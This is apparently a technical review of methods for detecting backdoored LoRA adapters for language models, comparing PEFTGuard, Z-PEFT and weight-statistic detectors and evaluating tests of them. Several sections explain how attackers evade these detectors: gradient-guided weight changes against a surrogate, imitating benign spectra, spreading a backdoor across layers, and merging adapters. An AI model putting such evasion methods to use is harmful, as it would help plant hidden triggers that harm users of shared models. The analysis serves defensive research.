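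The single-layer detector did poorly even when it was trained and tested on the same trigger, with an AUROC of 0.452 for rare words, 0.413 for sentence structure and 0.640 for biblical style. We therefore can't use its low score in the table to judge how well it transfers from one attack to another, but the score is good evidence that a detector can be perfect on its developers' adapters and useless on someone else's.

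Z-PEFT's accuracy on the four unseen attacks ranged from 89 to 97 per cent, but as with its other accuracy figures, the threshold was set using knowledge of how many test adapters were backdoored. PEFTGuard's accuracy was 50 per cent, but it had to use the threshold it had learned. Comparing these figures directly would therefore make Z-PEFT look far better than the evidence supports.

### A wider mixture

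Pitzalis and colleagues then trained Z-PEFT on a much more varied pool, with several tasks, six attacks, five adapter types and ranks from 8 to 2,048, and left out one attack at a time. This is closer to what a hub would do. AUROCs on the news-classification attacks stayed high, between 0.878 and 0.998.

The exception was an attack called Alpaca, on which the AUROC fell to 0.635. In this attack, the nonsense word "SolidGoldMagikarp" makes the model produce toxic text. The pool already contained rare-word triggers and another attack that produces toxic text, triggered by a sentence mentioning Manchester United, so only the combination was new. Accuracy was 64 per cent even with the favourable threshold. If the test set had equal numbers of clean and backdoored adapters, as this group's PADBench does, Z-PEFT missed 36 per cent of the backdoors and flagged 36 per cent of the clean adapters.

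Training on a wider variety of attacks did not always help. On the Manchester United attack at rank 256, Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.9999 when it trained only on other ranks of the same attack, and 0.887 when it trained on the whole pool, which also included unrelated attacks. This may be because Z-PEFT has to use a single set of weights for attacks that leave different traces. It relied mainly on concentration and kurtosis for the rare-word attack, but on stable rank for backdoored AdaLoRA adapters.

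### New ranks and new base models

Changing only an adapter's rank rarely evades PEFTGuard or Z-PEFT. PEFTGuard, trained on adapters of rank 256, was at least 98 per cent accurate at ranks from 8 to 1,024 and 96 per cent accurate at rank 2,048. When Pitzalis and colleagues left one rank at a time out of training, Z-PEFT's AUROC was at least 0.98 at ranks up to 1,024 and 0.96 at rank 2,048.

The one-number detector by Lelle is much more sensitive to adapter rank. It separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly at ranks 8, 16 and 32, but only with a different threshold for each rank. The threshold for rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This is easy to fix because the rank is visible in the adapter file. Dropping to rank 8 may also make the attack less effective. With 25 poisoned training examples, the attack success rate averaged 53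 per cent at rank 8 and 100 per cent at ranks 16 and 32.

Detection is harder on a new base model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a larger relative of the model Lelle started with, the same statistic's AUROC fell from 1.000 to about 0.65. None of the 19 candidate statistics exceeded 0.70, and the best caught 9 of 19 backdoored adapters when Lelle set the threshold to allow no false alarms. Some of those 19 adapters had backdoors that barely worked, which makes the figures look somewhat worse than they should. But the adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had a 96 per cent attack success rate and the same average score as the clean ones. The random numbers from which training started affected the score more than the backdoor did.

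On a small Llama model, the spread of update sizes was again close to useless (0.556), but the average update size perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. This is weak evidence, because a useless statistic would rank all three backdoored adapters highest one time in 20 by chance, and there were 19 statistics to choose from.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) quotes a similar conclusion from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection: weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Size alone can't explain this, since PEFTGuard was almost perfect on a 13-billion-parameter model after training on adapters for that model. However, PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever the dimensions of the base model change, so a hub would need many labelled adapters for every model it covers.

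### When the ranking is upside down

The worst failures occur when the adapter type is new to the detector. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on four variants. Accuracy was at least 99 per cent for LoRA+, QLoRA (which trains on a compressed copy of the base model) and DoRA (which handles the size and direction of a weight change separately). For AdaLoRA, accuracy was 50 per cent and the AUROC was 0.000. When Z-PEFT was tested on adapter types left out of its training, its AUROC was 0.263 for AdaLoRA and above 0.99 for each of the others.

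Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. PEFTGuard's AUROC of 0 on AdaLoRA adapters means that its scores separated clean adapters from backdoored ones perfectly but in the wrong order, with every clean adapter scored as more suspicious than every backdoored one. For example, if two clean adapters scored 0.4 and 0.3 and two backdoored ones scored 0.2 and 0.1, the backdoored adapter would have the lower score in all four possible pairs of one clean and one backdoored adapter.

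Reversing the score would make the detector perfect on AdaLoRA adapters, but it would lower the AUROC on ordinary LoRA adapters from 1.000 to 0.000. A defender could reverse it for AdaLoRA alone, but would need labelled backdoored AdaLoRA adapters to find out that the ranking is reversed there. A defender who has those can train on them instead, and both detectors separated AdaLoRA adapters perfectly after that training. A rule based on the adapter's type would also rely on information from the attacker, who writes the configuration file that states the type. With a truly new kind of adapter, the defender can't tell whether the ranking is right, random or reversed.

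Nobody has a full explanation of the reversal. Sun and colleagues suggest that adjusting the rank during training, as AdaLoRA does, leads to a different backdoor pattern. Low rank is not the cause, because the LoRA+ group also had rank 8 and caused no trouble. *PEFTGuard*'s summary still claims transfer across adapter types without qualification, and the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the claim without the AdaLoRA exception.

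The numbers may overstate how much this helps an attacker, because the AdaLoRA backdoors in PADBench hardly work. Most of the files that confused the detectors were therefore not much of a threat. An attacker would need an AdaLoRA adapter with a reliable backdoor, and these tests didn't include one. I think the result is more useful as a warning that what the detectors flag as suspicious can reverse completely when a harmless training choice changes.

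### Unfamiliar or evasive?

A detector can also miss a backdoor because its designers focused on a different part of the model. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reads a one-page summary of a weight change and decides whether to flag it. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and none of 80 clean ones, but it also flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Those adapters changed only attention, so the summary's table of feed-forward matrices was empty. The same language model flagged 41 of the 48 when it instead read a comparison of the models' outputs, so most of the backdoors had a detectable effect on behavior.

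The evasion rate can therefore reach 100 per cent even when the attacker does not try to evade the detector. The attacker in that case needed no knowledge of the detector, no surrogate and no extra training, and did not have to weaken the backdoor.

A detector that handles unfamiliar attacks can still fail against deliberate evasion. Khilar built a method that looks for a trigger word in the weights of fully fine-tuned models, using only clean models for comparison, and fixed its rules in writing before creating the backdoors for the main test. The method named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, on two small models. It failed on all eight models in which Khilar, playing the attacker, had suppressed the signal it measures.

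Once a defender has examples of an unfamiliar attack, retraining may be enough. Z-PEFT's AUROC on Alpaca rose from 0.635 to 1.000 after retraining, and PEFTGuard needed only about a hundred adapters to learn a new group. An adaptive attacker, however, can inspect the retrained detector and try again.

To show that shaping the weights works, a study therefore needs a control group of unshaped backdoored adapters with the same trigger, type, rank and base model. If a detector passes 70 per cent of the shaped adapters as clean and 65 per cent of the controls, shaping accounts for about five points, whereas if it passes only 2 per cent of the controls, shaping accounts for nearly all of the 70. Without controls, a method that has no effect would have appeared to succeed almost every time when tested with inserted-sentence backdoors against a PEFTGuard detector trained only on rare-word triggers.

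## What happened when attackers optimised against a trained detector?

Sun and colleagues tried to evade PEFTGuard themselves. They took backdoored adapters that PEFTGuard always flagged, altered the finished weights, and measured how many adapters then passed and how well they still worked. After one of the alterations, every adapter passed, clean accuracy hardly changed, and probably more than 40 per cent of the adapters still had a working backdoor. This result is evidence against their conclusion that PEFTGuard is robust because evading it damages the adapter.

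### How the attacker chose the changes

The adapters classify film reviews and run on Llama-2-7B. Before the attack, they labelled 97.1 per cent of ordinary reviews correctly and had an attack success rate of 99.9 per cent. The trigger was probably an inserted sentence, because the adapters in PADBench with that trigger have almost the same scores.

The attacker does not have the defender's copy of PEFTGuard but trains a surrogate on the same adapters with the same settings. This surrogate is close to the best an attacker could have, since the two detectors should differ only through randomness in training. The attacker alters a backdoored adapter so that the surrogate rates it as less suspicious, then submits it to the real detector.

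Sun and colleagues tried both random noise, which requires no knowledge of the detector, and changes guided by the surrogate's gradient. The gradient shows how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the suspicion score.

Guidance makes an enormous difference when there are so many weights. If g is the gradient and δ is a small change to all the weights, the score changes by about

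g · δ = ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. The attacker can line δ up with the gradient, which makes the cosine 1 or −1. A random δ is almost at right angles to the gradient, with a cosine of around 1/√n for n weights. The B and A matrices of one of these adapters hold about 134 million numbers, so a guided change moves the score roughly 11,600 times as far as random noise of the same overall size.

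Some of the guided attacks computed the gradient once and changed the weights in a single step. Others took repeated small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Sun and colleagues used two closely related methods that work this way, I-FGSM and PGD. They also tried five versions of C&W, which looks for a small change that will fool the detector. The table gives averages for each attack.

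| Change to the adapter | Evasion rate | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Random noise, weak | 0% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Random noise, medium | 0% | 98.8% | 94.7% |
| Random noise, strong | 0% | 79.3% | 64.6% |
| Single step, weak | 14% | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| Single step, strong | 92% | 13.9% | 44.9% |
| I-FGSM, weak | 16% | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| I-FGSM, medium | 65% | 79.1% | 97.1% |
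| I-FGSM, strong | 100% | 45.5% | 96.9% |
| PGD, weak | 21% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| PGD, medium | 65% | 78.6% | 97.1% |
| PGD, strong | 100% | 40.8% | 83.4% |
| C&W, version 1 | 34% | 94.0% | 97.1% |
| C&W, version 2 | 83.5% | 8.2% | 73.4% |
| C&W, version 3 | 67% | 61.1% | 97.1% |
| C&W, version 4 | 70.8% | 0% | 0% |
| C&W, version 5 | 86.8% | 57.0% | 97.0% |

### Noise, single steps and repeated steps

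Random noise never enabled an adapter to evade PEFTGuard. The strongest noise reduced the adapters' clean accuracy by a third and their attack success by a fifth, but PEFTGuard still flagged them all. A second kind of noise, which disturbed only some of the weights, didn't affect detection either. PEFTGuard therefore does not depend on a fragile pattern that any disturbance would hide. But noise is a poor test of an adaptive attacker, because it doesn't use what the attacker knows.

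The single-step attack evaded PEFTGuard but greatly reduced the adapters' accuracy. At the stronger setting, 92 per cent of adapters passed the detector, but they labelled fewer than half of ordinary reviews correctly. Random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would score about 50 per cent, so many of these adapters were probably no longer giving a valid answer. An attacker has no use for such an adapter, and users would soon discard it.

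Repeated steps did much less damage to the adapter. The weak versions of the single-step attack and I-FGSM, which repeats the step, had similar evasion rates of 14 and 16 per cent. The single step reduced the attack success rate to 84.3 per cent and clean accuracy to 90.8 per cent, while I-FGSM left them at 98.3 and 97.1 per cent. A tester who had tried only single steps would have found that evasion either rarely succeeded or badly damaged the adapter, and could reasonably have called PEFTGuard robust. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, warns against relying solely on weak attacks and uses this single-step method as its example.

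### Is evasion too costly for the attacker?

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest attacks evade detection at rates of up to 100 per cent. They argue that these attacks also cause "a notable decrease" in both clean accuracy and attack success, "representing a considerable cost to the adversary".

The attacks that matter most barely reduced clean accuracy. Strong I-FGSM had an evasion rate of 100 per cent and reduced clean accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Version 5 of C&W had an evasion rate of 86.8 per cent and reduced it by 0.1 points. Someone who downloaded one of these adapters to classify film reviews would not notice the drop in accuracy.

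The attack success rate fell, and it fell further as the evasion rate rose. This is some evidence for the trade-off between strength and stealth that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected. But the success rates are averages over all the altered adapters, including those PEFTGuard caught. An attacker cares about the adapters that passed, and Sun and colleagues do not report how well the backdoors worked in those.

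The averages do set a minimum. Suppose the test of medium I-FGSM used 100 adapters, of which 65 passed and 35 did not. Counting a perfect backdoor as 1, the success rates of all 100 add up to 79.1. The worst case for the attacker is that all 35 of the adapters that PEFTGuard caught had perfect backdoors. They would account for 35 of the 79.1, which leaves 44.1 for the 65 that passed. The average attack success rate among those 65 is therefore at least

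(0.791 − 0.35) / 0.65 = 0.68.

This assumes that the evasion rate and the attack success rate cover the same adapters, which the paper implies but does not state. The evasion rate has a margin of 13 percentage points, probably because Sun and colleagues trained the detector several times. The minimum would be 0.60 if the true rate were 52 per cent, and 0.73 if it were 78 per cent. For version 5 of C&W, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.50.

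After medium I-FGSM, nearly two thirds of the adapters passed the detector, performed their advertised task as well as before, and on average gave the attacker's answer to at least 68 per cent of triggered reviews. An adapter without the backdoor gives that answer to about 4.6 per cent, according to Sun and colleagues.

### Some backdoors survived and others did not

An average attack success rate of 45.5 per cent after strong I-FGSM could mean that every backdoor worked about half the time, or that about half worked almost perfectly and the rest hardly worked. The second possibility is much better for the attacker, who can discard the failures before publishing.

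The published figures make the second possibility much more likely. Sun and colleagues give the rate as 0.455 ± 0.481 without defining the second number, which is almost certainly the standard deviation across adapters. It is too large to be the standard error of an average, unless they tested only one or two adapters. It is also unlikely to be the variation between training runs of the detector, because the attack success rate after strong random noise has a ± value of 0.379, and random noise does not depend on any detector.

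The standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 can be at most about 0.5, which happens only when half the scores are 0 and half are 1. A standard deviation of 0.481 is close to that maximum, so most of the backdoors must have either survived nearly intact or almost disappeared.

We can also calculate how many survived. Let x be the attack success rate of one adapter, m the mean and s the standard deviation. The average of x(1 − x) is

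m − m² − s² = 0.455 − 0.207 − 0.231 = 0.017.

If a backdoor works a fraction x of the time, and x is below one half, then x is less than 2x(1 − x). Adapters whose backdoors work less than half the time therefore contribute at most 2 × 0.017 = 0.034 to the mean of 0.455. At least 0.42 must come from adapters whose backdoors work at least half the time. No adapter can score more than 1, so these adapters make up at least 42 per cent of the group. All of them passed PEFTGuard, because the evasion rate was 100 per cent.

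For medium I-FGSM, the same method shows that at least 71 per cent of the adapters kept a backdoor that worked at least half the time. Since 65 per cent passed, at least 36 per cent did both. The guaranteed minimum share of adapters usable by the attacker is higher for the strong version, although its average attack success rate is lower.

An attacker using strong I-FGSM would therefore need two or three candidates, on average, to get one that passes the detector and works. Sun and colleagues note that backdooring an adapter takes only consumer-grade graphics cards and minimal training resources. Evasion in this experiment probably takes a few extra adapters, which would not deter a serious attacker.

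Some adapters evaded PEFTGuard with their backdoors intact, which suggests that PEFTGuard was not detecting the backdoor itself. In these adapters, the attacker removed or masked whatever the detector was responding to. In the adapters whose backdoors disappeared, the attacker may have evaded detection by weakening the backdoor.

### Why a determined attacker could probably do better

These figures are best read as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against PEFTGuard. The attacker altered the adapters only after training, and chose the changes for their effect on the surrogate's score. The attacker did not try to keep the backdoors working, so those that survived did so largely by luck. An attacker who tried both to fool the detector and to preserve the backdoors from the start of training might lose fewer backdoors.

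The attacker also had to optimise against a surrogate, so could not tell which files would pass the real detector. After medium I-FGSM, PEFTGuard caught 35 per cent of the adapters. An attacker with the exact detector would have known which ones and would not have published them. This advantage matters less for strong I-FGSM, since all of those adapters passed.

Sun and colleagues report each attack separately, but an attacker can try several on the same adapter and keep the best result. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on defences for image classifiers, recommends scoring each example by the most successful attack on it. If one attack succeeds on adapters 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on adapters 41 to 80, each has a success rate of 40 per cent, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 80 per cent.

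The choice of attacks was also fairly conventional. All the guided methods came from research on image classifiers, where the attacker wants to change a picture without anyone noticing. An adapter only has to keep working, which may leave more room for changes. Carlini and colleagues warn that even good existing attacks may work poorly against a new defence because researchers developed and tuned them against older ones. They add that attacks often fail only because someone made a correctable mistake in applying them.

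Sun and colleagues do not specify whether they changed B and A or the product BA, which PEFTGuard takes as input. A changed product would generally not factor into two thin matrices of the same rank, so an attacker could not publish it as an ordinary LoRA file of that rank. If Sun and colleagues did change the product, their results may make evasion look somewhat easier than it would be for an attacker limited to changing B and A.

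The experiment also covers one task, one base model and apparently one trigger. Evasion could be harder or easier with others. Film-review classification is a simple task with two possible answers, and the same changes might degrade performance more in an adapter that writes code or holds conversations.

### What would a convincing test report?

A test of an adaptive attack has to show that a backdoored adapter evaded a detector someone would deploy, and that its backdoor still worked. PEFTGuard's test meets some of these requirements.

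| What the test should include | What PEFTGuard's test included |
|---|---|
| The share of adapters that pass and still have a working backdoor | Separate averages only |
| Performance on the advertised task | Clean accuracy on film reviews |
| An attacker with the exact detector | A surrogate with the same training data and settings |
| A fixed, low false positive rate | No false positive rate for this test |
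| The same adapters without any attempt at evasion | Yes, and none of them passed |

PEFTGuard flagged every unaltered adapter in the control group, so the evasion was due entirely to the alterations and not to the detector failing on an unfamiliar trigger.

The missing false positive rate is a serious problem because an evasion rate depends on where the defender sets the threshold. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* shows this dependence, although it concerns fully fine-tuned models and involves no deliberate evasion. One scripted detector caught 15 of 47 backdoored models at its preset threshold, where it flagged none of 320 clean ones. With a threshold that allowed a false positive rate of up to 2.2 per cent, it caught 40 of the same 47, which reduced its miss rate from 68 to 15 per cent.

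PEFTGuard might similarly have caught more of the altered adapters with a lower threshold. If their scores fell just below the threshold, lowering it could catch many of them with only a few more false alarms. If they scored the same as clean adapters, no threshold would separate the two groups. Sun and colleagues report only whether each adapter passed, so their results don't show which of these happened.

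To measure a low false positive rate, a study needs many more clean adapters than the 50 in a typical PADBench test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, it would have to run the detector on about 300 clean adapters without a false alarm. The clean adapters should also resemble those people upload. *TokenScanner* (2026), a detector for adapters that generate images, used 840 popular public adapters as its clean test set, which is much closer to what a hub hosts than 50 adapters trained for one benchmark.

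*Obfuscated Gradients* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified. If the defenders then change the detector, even just by retraining it on the adapters that got through, the old result no longer applies and they need a new attack. The attacker should have the final detector, including its parameters and threshold, because an attack developed on a surrogate may fail simply because the surrogate is a bad copy.

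Finally, the study should define in advance a working backdoor and a useful adapter. For example, it could require an attack success rate of at least 50 per cent and a loss of no more than one point of clean accuracy. It can then count the adapters that meet both conditions and pass the detector. It should also publish the results for each adapter, so that readers who consider a 20 per cent success rate dangerous can recount using that threshold.

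### Have newer detectors passed such a test?

As of December 2026, no published test on adapters appears to meet all five conditions, and most of the newer detectors have not been tested against an adaptive attacker. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not include such an attacker in their tests. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test Z-PEFT against adapters that imitate the spectral statistics of benign ones, though they call this an important direction for future work. The gap is significant because Z-PEFT uses only those statistics.

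*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* also does not test adaptive attackers. It raises the further concern that a malicious supplier might be able to influence the language model's judgement as well as hide the backdoor, because whoever supplies the weights partly controls the summary that the language model reads.

Detectors that run the model also need such a test. *LoRAScan* (Obidov et al., 2026) describes a detector that monitors activity inside the adapter while it processes a prompt. Obidov and colleagues tested the detector on 75 adapters from an existing benchmark, none of them designed to evade it, and they acknowledge that attackers might use their findings to design better attacks.

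The same gap exists outside work on adapters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which studies malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads, notes that many academic evaluations of defences use only non-adaptive attacks. These are a useful baseline but can make a defence look safer than it is. Even a defence that has passed its developers' own tests may need retesting. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences for image classifiers, all of which already had robustness evaluations, and developed new attacks tailored to them.

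Sun and colleagues went further than most by attacking their own detector and publishing the results in enough detail for others to check. The easiest improvement would be to release the results for each altered adapter. That would replace the minimum of 42 per cent with an exact figure and would not require training new adapters.

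## Can a harmful update be made to look like a benign one?

The attack on PEFTGuard altered the weights of finished adapters until a trained detector classified them differently. An attacker could also exploit properties of an adapter that a detector doesn't measure. If a harmful update and a benign one produce the same measurements, no classifier trained on those measurements can tell them apart, so retraining the detector won't help. A few lines of arithmetic prove that different updates can produce the same measurements in spectral detectors, but it is much harder to determine whether an attacker can use this to hide a working backdoor.

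### Different updates with the same statistics

Two different updates can agree on all five statistics that the single-layer detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues computes for each matrix. For example, update P has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and update Q has the rows (0, 3) and (1, 0). Both have the singular values 3 and 1, and both contain the same four entries in a different order, so all five statistics match.

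| Statistic | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 3 | 3 |
| Frobenius norm | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Concentration | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Kurtosis of the entries | 2.00 | 2.00 |

But given the input (1, 0), P outputs (3, 0) and Q outputs (0, 1). If the first output number counted in favour of "harmless" and the second in favour of "harmful", the two updates would push the same message towards opposite labels.

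Rearranging the rows and columns of a full-size matrix also leaves its singular values and its set of entries unchanged, so the five statistics stay the same while the behaviour changes. The singular values also leave out most of what defines an update. A rank-16 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096 − 16) = 130,816 independent numbers, and the singular values fix 16 of them. The other 130,800 determine which input patterns the update responds to and how it changes the output.

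Z-PEFT describes a Llama-2-7B adapter with far more numbers, 49,152, but it has the same weakness because it calculates all of them from singular values. Suppose we rotate all the input patterns in a layer, replacing each update ΔW with ΔWR, where R is a rotation. A rotation doesn't change the length of any input, so every slice of the update keeps its singular values. If the query and value updates share the same R, their sum keeps its singular values too. All 49,152 numbers stay the same, although the adapter now responds to different patterns.

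A trigger reaches the layer as one of these patterns, so two adapters with entirely different triggers can look identical to Z-PEFT. This is partly an advantage. Pitzalis and colleagues chose spectral measurements because they make it harder for the detector to memorise the traces of particular triggers, and Z-PEFT did transfer fairly well to new triggers. But the information they discarded to achieve this could also distinguish a harmful link from a harmless one.

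PEFTGuard doesn't have this blind spot, since it reads every entry and would receive different grids for P and Q.

The example proves that the statistics do not determine behaviour, but it doesn't show that anyone can train a backdoor with a benign spectrum. Rotating a finished adapter at random would destroy both its backdoor and its skill, because an adapter has to match the patterns that the rest of the model produces and can use. An attacker would need a single update that does the advertised job, contains the backdoor and has an ordinary spectrum. Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested their detectors against an attacker who tries to build such an update.

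### How ordinary do backdoors already look?

Some working backdoors have a nearly ordinary spectrum without being designed to. The best evidence is that Lelle's 19 summary statistics, which included measures of entropy and concentration as well as size, failed on the larger Qwen model. But these statistics were averages and extremes over the whole adapter, so a detector that looked at each matrix separately might have done better.

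Pitzalis and colleagues describe one backdoored adapter that Z-PEFT narrowly missed. Several of its measurements, including effective rank, suggested a backdoor, but its norms and entropy suggested that it was clean. Its total score was −0.04, equivalent to a 49 per cent probability of a backdoor and just below the decision boundary of zero. Most adapters score much further from the boundary. In another pair they examined, the clean adapter scored −15.55 and the backdoored one 16.26. To evade detection, an attacker starting with that backdoored adapter would have to change its measurements a great deal, and nobody has measured how much of the backdoor would survive.

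The size of an update is also of little use to the single-layer detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each statistic on its own and averaged the results over the four attention matrices. The average AUROC for the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm was between 0.57 and 0.65 in all three model families. For concentration, entropy and kurtosis, it was between 0.75 and 0.98. An ordinary backdoored adapter is therefore already similar to a clean one in size, and differs mainly in the shape of its spectrum and the distribution of its entries.

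The shape of a benign update depends on the model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had to score each statistic without regard to direction, because a statistic that is higher in backdoored adapters for one model may be lower in those for another. An attacker who knew the general method but had no labelled adapters for the base model might therefore change a statistic in the wrong direction. PADBench and similar collections reduce this difficulty for the models they cover.

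A logistic regression also can't flag an adapter for looking too benign. It adds up weighted measurements, so if an even spectrum lowers the suspicion score, an unnaturally even one lowers it further. An attacker would only have to get the adapter onto the benign side of the decision boundary, without imitating any real clean adapter. A defender could make this harder by also flagging adapters whose measurements fall above or below the range of known clean ones, but this would cause more false alarms on unusual but harmless uploads.

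### How strong does a harmful update have to be?

A backdoor has to override the model's normal behavior, which suggests that the attacker can't make it arbitrarily weak. Luong and Chen come closest to a theory of this. They studied the reverse case, in which a clean adapter has to override a backdoor in the base model, and found that success depends on both the strength and the direction of the update.

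For a simplified model with a single linear layer, they proved that the clean adapter wins once its update is multiplied by more than

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ).

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the base matrix and the update. The number ρ_bd, from 0 to 1, measures how directly the base model's backdoor pushes a triggered input towards the wrong answer. The number ρ_eff measures how directly the update pushes towards the right answer, minus the most that the trigger could disturb that push.

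Suppose ρ_bd is 0.4 and the base matrix's largest singular value is 20 times that of the update. If ρ_eff is 0.8, the update has to be 10 times stronger to guarantee success. If ρ_eff is 0.1, it has to be 80 times stronger. The update's spectrum could be the same in both cases, because ρ_eff depends on direction.

Luong and Chen saw a similar threshold in a real model. They trained a clean adapter on a backdoored Llama model and gradually increased its strength. The backdoor's attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first, then dropped sharply. At 128 times the adapter's original strength, the model also lost accuracy on ordinary inputs, so increasing the strength alone was a crude way to override the backdoor.

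The algebra is the same whichever side is malicious. A harmful update in a clean model also has to outweigh the model's preference for the correct answer, and it needs less strength to do so if it points in a more effective direction. It still needs some minimum strength, because for an input of length one, an update cannot change a layer's output by more than σ₁, whatever its direction. If the model strongly prefers the correct answer, a single update with a small σ₁ cannot reverse that preference.

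I don't think this minimum protects the defender much. A clean adapter also needs enough strength to change the model's answers, so a backdoor that needs no more strength than an ordinary skill could fit within a normal spectrum. Luong and Chen's experiments don't show how many backdoors meet that condition, since all of their adapters were clean. The minimum also applies to one layer at a time, and a typical adapter changes every layer, so many small changes could add up to a large effect.

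### Where detectors look and where backdoors sit

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues name spreading the malicious change over more matrices, or over more directions within each matrix, as a likely way to evade their detector. The attacker's aim would be to keep any one part of the change from standing out. How well this would work depends on which parts of the model a detector checks and how it combines the results.

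Lelle replaced some of a backdoored adapter's outputs with those of a clean one, four layers at a time. This experiment is the most direct evidence of where a backdoor is located. Before any replacement, the trigger worked on 22 of 30 inputs (73 per cent). The table compares these results with the average growth of each type of update in backdoored adapters.

| Matrix | Growth of the update | Lowest attack success after replacement | Groups of layers, out of 25, where attack success fell below 30% |
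|---|---|---|---|
| Value (attention) | 0.4% | 47% | 0 |
| Gate (feed-forward) | 2.9% | 10% | 6 |
| Down (feed-forward) | 1.9% | 3% | 13 |

Gate updates grew about 1.5 times as much as down updates, but replacing the down outputs disrupted the backdoor more severely and in more places. A detector that measures growth is therefore picking up a side effect of learning the backdoor, which may be only loosely connected to the part that makes it work. Lelle first proposed that the backdoor ran through the gate matrices, because they grew most, but dropped the idea after this experiment.

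The backdoor depended mainly on layers 14 to 25 of 28. This range includes layer 21, but the single-layer detector uses only the attention matrices in that layer. The evidence is limited to one backdoored adapter, one clean adapter and 30 inputs. Replacing four layers at a time also makes the exact location uncertain. In a larger Qwen model, the updates to the up projections grew more than those to the gate projections, so at least the pattern of growth varies between models.

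An attacker might also hide a backdoor in an earlier layer, since Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that clean and backdoored adapters were much harder to tell apart at layer 9 than at layer 21. But their separation score combines four measures, none of which is attack success. A backdoor at layer 9 might be harder to detect only because it hardly works, in which case putting it there wouldn't help the attacker.

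Z-PEFT is less exposed to a change of location because it measures every layer without depending mainly on any one. Pitzalis and colleagues calculated how much each measurement contributed to its decisions and found that the value matrices had the largest share overall, and that the most influential measurements came mainly from layers 20 and 26. But no group of measurements for one statistic, in one head of one matrix, contributed more than about 0.17 to the score on average, compared with a total of 16.26 for the backdoored adapter described above.

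However, the top 20 per cent of these groups accounted for about 95 per cent of the total contribution to the decisions. This analysis shows where Z-PEFT finds evidence of a backdoor, which may not be where the backdoor operates. Every adapter tested changed only query and value matrices, so the results can't show whether the feed-forward matrices would have been more informative.

### Does spreading make a backdoor harder to detect?

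Spreading a backdoor across many updates helps it evade a detector that looks for one unusual update, but not necessarily one that adds up evidence from all of them. Suppose an adapter has 196 updates and a detector takes one measurement from each. In clean adapters, these measurements vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A backdoor raises each measurement by 0.5.

No single update would look suspicious, because about 31 per cent of the measurements in a clean adapter are above 0.5. But the total rises by 196 × 0.5 = 98. If the random variations are independent, the total for clean adapters has a standard deviation of √196 = 14, so the backdoored adapter is seven standard deviations above the clean average and easy to catch.

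The result no longer holds if the variations are not independent. Suppose some training runs make every update larger and others make every update smaller. In the extreme case, where all 196 measurements rise and fall together, the total has a standard deviation of 196. The backdoor's 98 is then only half a standard deviation, and adding up the measurements doesn't help.

This may partly explain why Lelle's detector failed on the larger Qwen model, where the random numbers used to start training affected the score more than the backdoor did. If so, a defender could improve detection by correcting for differences between training runs, for example by comparing some updates with others in the same adapter. Lelle's best statistic on the small model already does something like this, since it measures how much the 196 updates differ in size.

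Because of that choice, Lelle's score would not change if every update grew by the same amount, since the differences between them would stay the same. The average size would rise, though, and average size alone had an AUROC of 0.983 on the small model. Using both statistics would force an attacker to control both, which may be harder than controlling either alone. No published experiment has tested an adapter that an attacker deliberately spread in this way.

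Research on image classifiers offers some indirect evidence. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published attacks, many of which hide the trigger in the image or hide its effect on the model's internal activity. Every attack failed against at least one defence that changes the model's parameters by removing suspicious neurons or training the model further. The most effective of these defences reduced the success rate of every attack to 24 per cent or less.

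In a study by Xu and colleagues, making the trigger invisible to people did not keep the backdoor from showing in the model's weights. Four methods that remove neurons cut the success rate of an attack with a visible patch from 100 per cent to an average of 34 per cent. For an attack that distorts the image too slightly for people to notice, the same methods cut the rate from 99 per cent to an average of 3 per cent. The researchers suggest that an attack which changes the image less needs a stronger response inside the model. They found that some neurons in the backdoored models reacted much more strongly to the trigger than any neuron in a clean model.

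One backdoor attack limits how far it changes the model's parameters. It still succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time after each of nine defences that try to repair the model. This shows that a backdoor does not need concentrated changes, at least in an image classifier when the attacker controls all the weights. The result is weaker evidence about adapters, which have far fewer directions to spread a change over. An update that resists repair may also still look suspicious to a detector.

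### Mixing a harmful update with a benign one

An attacker could also add a small amount of a harmful update to a benign one. *LoRATK* (2025) reports that a single backdoored adapter can be merged with several useful adapters without further training, and that the merged adapters keep both the backdoor and the useful skills. Merging is also a common and legitimate way to combine skills, so a hub can't treat every merged adapter as suspicious.

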